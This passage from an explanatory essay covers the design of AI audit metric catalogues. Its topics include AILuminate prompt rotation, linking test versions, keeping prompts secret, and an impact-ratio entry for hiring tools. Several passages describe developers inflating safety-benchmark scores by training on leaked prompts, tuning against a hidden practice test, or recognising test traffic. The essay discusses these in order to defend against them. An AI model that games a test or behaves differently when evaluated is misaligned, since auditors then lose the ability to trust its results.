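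The organisers wanted practical experience, not a controlled comparison, so the pilot can't show whether tailored tests found more faults than a standard list would have in the same 17 products.

The work has continued in a permanent programme that began in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the programme follows eleven governance principles, which Singapore has mapped to American and international frameworks, and that companies test their systems against shared benchmarks. Shared principles and benchmarks, plus tests for each application, are close to a common core with additions.

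### A common core with additions

Combining a fixed core of metrics with local additions keeps most of the advantages of a fixed list if the core is small and exact. For hiring tools, the core could be the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates, the impact ratio for each position and the amount of missing data. The rail operator might add measures of how often reviewers look beyond the top-ranked applicants and whether the tool's scores predict who completes safety training. Regulators could compare the core results across employers, while the operator would use both the core and added results to decide whether to keep the tool.

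Auditors need to be able to leave out a core metric that makes no sense in their setting, but they should publish the reason. Similarly, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) provides a template for documenting explainable AI metrics that requires a brief justification for any field marked as not applicable. Auditors should also register any metrics they add to the core set before computing them. Otherwise, a company could try 20 extra metrics and publish only the three with the best results.

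Adding metrics makes false alarms more likely, just as testing hundreds of positions does. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which metrics can cause a system to fail the audit and which only prompt a closer look. If many metrics can cause a failure, the auditor should use a stricter statistical test.

Readers then need to know what the auditor did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report cover six topics: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and the conditions under which the result becomes obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model or a change in the setting.

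Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for thorough coverage. The average over all topics was 0.86. Limitations scored highest, at 1.30, while access and resources scored 0.35 and selection and payment only 0.15. These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, and newer reports may disclose more. But a reader of a typical report from that period could not have judged whether the auditor had enough access to find a problem, or had a financial reason to avoid finding one.

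### Who owns an entry, and what prompts a change

Every entry needs an owner with the authority to correct it. In New York, DCWP wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its rule, so auditors who see a flaw in the formula can't change it themselves. David Manheim and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing more auditing standards could do harm, because many would be inconsistent or ignored. They proposed an audit standards board that would keep updating auditing methods as AI changes, and drew parallels with aviation, nuclear energy and financial accounting. Such a board would need people who understand the newest systems, and many of those people work for the companies it would help to regulate. It could reduce that conflict by publishing members' interests and the reasons for each decision.

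Existing catalogues and proposals have very different rules for updates.

| Catalogue or proposal | What prompts a change |
|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation's testing programme | Experience from successive tests, which the organisers use to refine the programme with industry |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | Measurements showing that individual test prompts no longer work well |
| ETSI's 18 metrics | Periodic review, with no set date |
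| Audit standards board | The board's judgement that methods no longer suit current AI |

AILuminate, a chatbot safety test, has the most precise rule. It is run by MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, and its first full version had 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons (2026) says it will replace prompts when they no longer distinguish between models, when nearly every model passes them, or when the results for different prompts become too closely related. After each replacement, it will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and commission new prompts to fill the gaps. It will also record who wrote each prompt, when and why. MLCommons is building the first parts of this system during 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

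The measurements draw on item response theory, which testing organisations also use for school and medical exams. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a prompt safely is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is how safe the model is, *b* is how difficult the prompt is, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Take two models with a *θ* of 0 and 1, and let *a* be 1. On a very easy prompt, with a *b* of −4, they answer safely 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. On a harder one, with a *b* of 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%. The harder prompt is much better at telling the two models apart, so a rule based on this ability would retire the easy one first.

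That rule suits a ranking better than a minimum standard. An easy prompt may be a question that people ask every day, and a future model could start to get it wrong. So a catalogue used for pass marks should keep some easy prompts and rotate them so that developers can't learn them.

Other prompts are hard to score. MLCommons cites research by Messing, who found that disagreement between judges over individual prompts accounted for 44–61% of the variation in safety scores. MLCommons plans to send the prompts that its AI judge can't score confidently to trained people, and to track how much of the test people have checked. Dropping those prompts would make the scores more stable, but the test would no longer cover some of the hardest cases.

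Review triggers based on measurements can miss changes that the test doesn't measure, such as a new law or a product's move to another country. A fixed review date catches some of these changes but may come too late. Editors can review each metric yearly, and also immediately if its prompts leak, its scores bunch near the top, the law changes, or a replay of real conversations contradicts the audit.

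### Linking an old version to a new one

Replacing easy prompts with harder ones lowers every model's score, even though no model has become less safe. Auditors can measure how much of a change comes from the test by running both versions on the same systems. The invented example below uses five chatbots, 500 prompts per version and a pass mark of 0.95 for version 1.

| Chatbot | Refusal rate, version 1 | Refusal rate, version 2 |
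|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The average falls from 0.94 to 0.84, and the scores are twice as spread out. No chatbot would reach the old pass mark on the new version. A simple way to convert it is to find the score that is equally far from the average, allowing for the wider spread:

new pass mark = 0.84 + 2 × (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.86.

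Chatbots A and B pass version 1, while A and C pass version 2. With 500 prompts, the margin of error for B's new score is about 0.03, so B may have failed by chance. The new version may also cover a kind of request that B handles badly. More prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If B still scored 0.84 on 5,000 prompts, the margin would be only 0.01, and the editors should look for a real difference in what the two versions measure.

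Linking can also let past gaming distort the new version's pass mark. Suppose all five developers had trained their chatbots on the version 1 prompts, which raised each score by 0.03. The true average on unfamiliar prompts would then have been 0.91, and the equivalent pass mark for the new version would be 0.84 + 2 × (0.95 − 0.91) = 0.92. Editors who used the inflated scores would set it at 0.86, making the test much easier to pass. They should therefore link versions using systems whose developers never had access to the old prompts, or using old prompts that have stayed secret.

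Every published result should name the versions of the test and the system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* counts a system as different after any change that affects the workflow from input to output. This rule is sensible given how much a scaffold can change a safety score, but a company that updates its product every week would need a new result every week. A short test on a few hundred prompts could show whether an update is large enough to require a full test.

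### Hidden prompts and outside scrutiny

Keeping prompts secret makes it harder to train a model on them. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them between a public practice test and a hidden official one. Developers can learn what kind of test to expect without seeing the official prompts.

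Secret test prompts tend to leak over time. If a chatbot refuses 90% of unfamiliar harmful requests and every request it has seen in training, it will reach a pass mark of 0.95 once half of the test prompts have leaked into its training data. A batch of new prompts would show that it still refuses only about 90% of unfamiliar requests.

Some leaks come from the testing itself. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set, chosen at random, and the same private evaluator as the official test. A developer who used it repeatedly could tune a model to the hidden prompts using only the scores, as Kaggle entrants could.

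MLCommons also arranges with AI companies to send its prompts through approved channels, because thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account would trigger the companies' defences against abuse. These channels may let a dishonest company recognise the test, so MLCommons should also send a small sample of prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the answers.

Technical safeguards can help keep the prompts secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind tests, which run in cryptographically secure environments. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare leaked prompts to exam questions that a student sees in advance. But secrecy also makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI's engineers found faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a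 secret test.

MLCommons publishes its methods and its reasons for changing prompts but keeps the prompts private. Outsiders can therefore criticise the rules but cannot check whether a particular prompt is ambiguous or badly translated. To allow such checks, a few independent reviewers could read the current prompts under a confidentiality agreement, and MLCommons could publish retired prompts along with the models' answers. Publishing retired prompts would show developers something about the style of future ones, but it would also let researchers check whether old scores were right. There is little reason to keep a formula such as the impact ratio secret, because applicants and courts need to know how an auditor calculated it.

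### Legal certainty and retirement

Companies need to know an audit's standard in advance. If the pass mark rises from 0.80 to 0.85 a month before the audit, a product that took a year to build may fail. But if the standard never changes, companies that have learned to game it can keep passing.

The editors could avoid much of this conflict by treating test prompts differently from formulas and pass marks. Replacing a leaked prompt with an equally difficult one leaves the standard unchanged, so they can do it at any time without notice. Changing a formula, a pass mark or the population they apply to changes what a company has to achieve. For these changes, the editors could give a year's notice, run both versions during that year, and then switch to the new one on a fixed date. Version numbers can show which kind of change was made. For example, 2.3 would become 2.4 when only the prompts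 are new, and 2.4 would become 3.0 when the standard changes.

Urgent dangers should be an exception. If researchers discover that a medical test misses a fatal kind of error, the regulator shouldn't wait a year to fix the test. The regulator could require a new test immediately without penalising companies for having relied on the old one.

Auditors should eventually retire some metrics from the catalogue. In 2025, Ayrton San Joaquin and colleagues published criteria for retiring benchmarks completely or in part. They warned that outdated benchmarks can exaggerate or hide models' abilities. Partial retirement is useful when only part of a test has failed. For example, an auditor could drop the copyright prompts from a safety test because judges can't score them consistently, but keep the prompts about chemical weapons. A saturated test of dangerous abilities can also remain useful for weaker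 models, since a low score may still rule out a danger.

Retired metrics should stay in the catalogue, with the date of retirement, the reason and the replacement. Laws and contracts may refer to a metric for years after auditors stop trusting it, and readers of old audits need to know what the results meant at the time.

### A catalogue entry for the impact ratio

The template by Gipiškis and Kurasova has separate fields for a metric's purpose, assumptions, known failures and gaming risk. The gaming field describes how someone could get a high score without improving the property the metric is meant to measure. For example, someone could raise the impact ratio by moving the selection to a stage the audit doesn't cover.

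Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The employer lowers the cut-off so that 90% of men and 80% of women pass, which raises the ratio to 0.89. Interviewers then reject people until only 50% of men and 35% of women remain, as before. The tool now passes its audit, but women's chances haven't changed.

The entry below adapts the template to hiring and adds an owner and a review date.

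| Field | Impact ratio, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named editor who doesn't work for a vendor or an audit firm |
| Purpose | To find jobs for which a tool selects one group less often than another, so that someone can investigate. The ratio doesn't establish illegal discrimination, or show that the tool picks good employees |
| Formula | A group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group |
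| Valid settings | Tools that select applicants for a job or an interview, where the auditor knows most applicants' groups. Outside the United States, the ratio measures the gap but has no particular legal meaning |
| Do not use for | Tools that flag people for something unwanted, tools that allocate care according to need, or datasets in which nobody made a selection |
| Unit of analysis | One position at one employer over a stated period. Auditors may combine similar positions that use the same model and cut-off if samples are small, but must explain why the positions are similar and give the numbers for each |
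| Pass mark | Investigate any ratio below 0.8 unless the numbers are too small to be informative. Also investigate a smaller gap if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice |
| Publish with it | Applicants and selections in each group, the number of people with missing data, a margin of error, and the ratio for the whole hiring process |
| Known failures | Opposite gaps cancel out when auditors combine different jobs. One person can change the result for a small group. A tool that picks people at random usually passes if the groups are large |
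| Gaming risk | The company can choose a favourable period, pool or set of test data, or move rejections to a later stage. The auditor should register these choices before seeing any results |
| Review date | 31 January 2027, because the EEOC plans to rescind parts of the guidelines behind the 0.8 rule, and then every year. Review earlier if a court or regulator changes the legal test |
| Retire if | Auditors can reliably measure who is qualified, and a metric that uses this information finds unfair tools more accurately |

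The rail operator could use this entry for its controllers. Suppose 60 men and 20 women apply in each of the 20 regions, and the tool passes 36 of the men and 9 of the women. The ratio is 0.75, but *z* in a single region is only about 1.2, well below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. The job, the model and the cut-off are the same everywhere, so the entry allows the auditor to combine the regions. With 1,200 men and 400 women, the ratio is still 0.75 but *z* is about 5.2, and the operator would have to investigate. If the operator also used the tool to hire accountants, the auditor would have to calculate their ratio separately.
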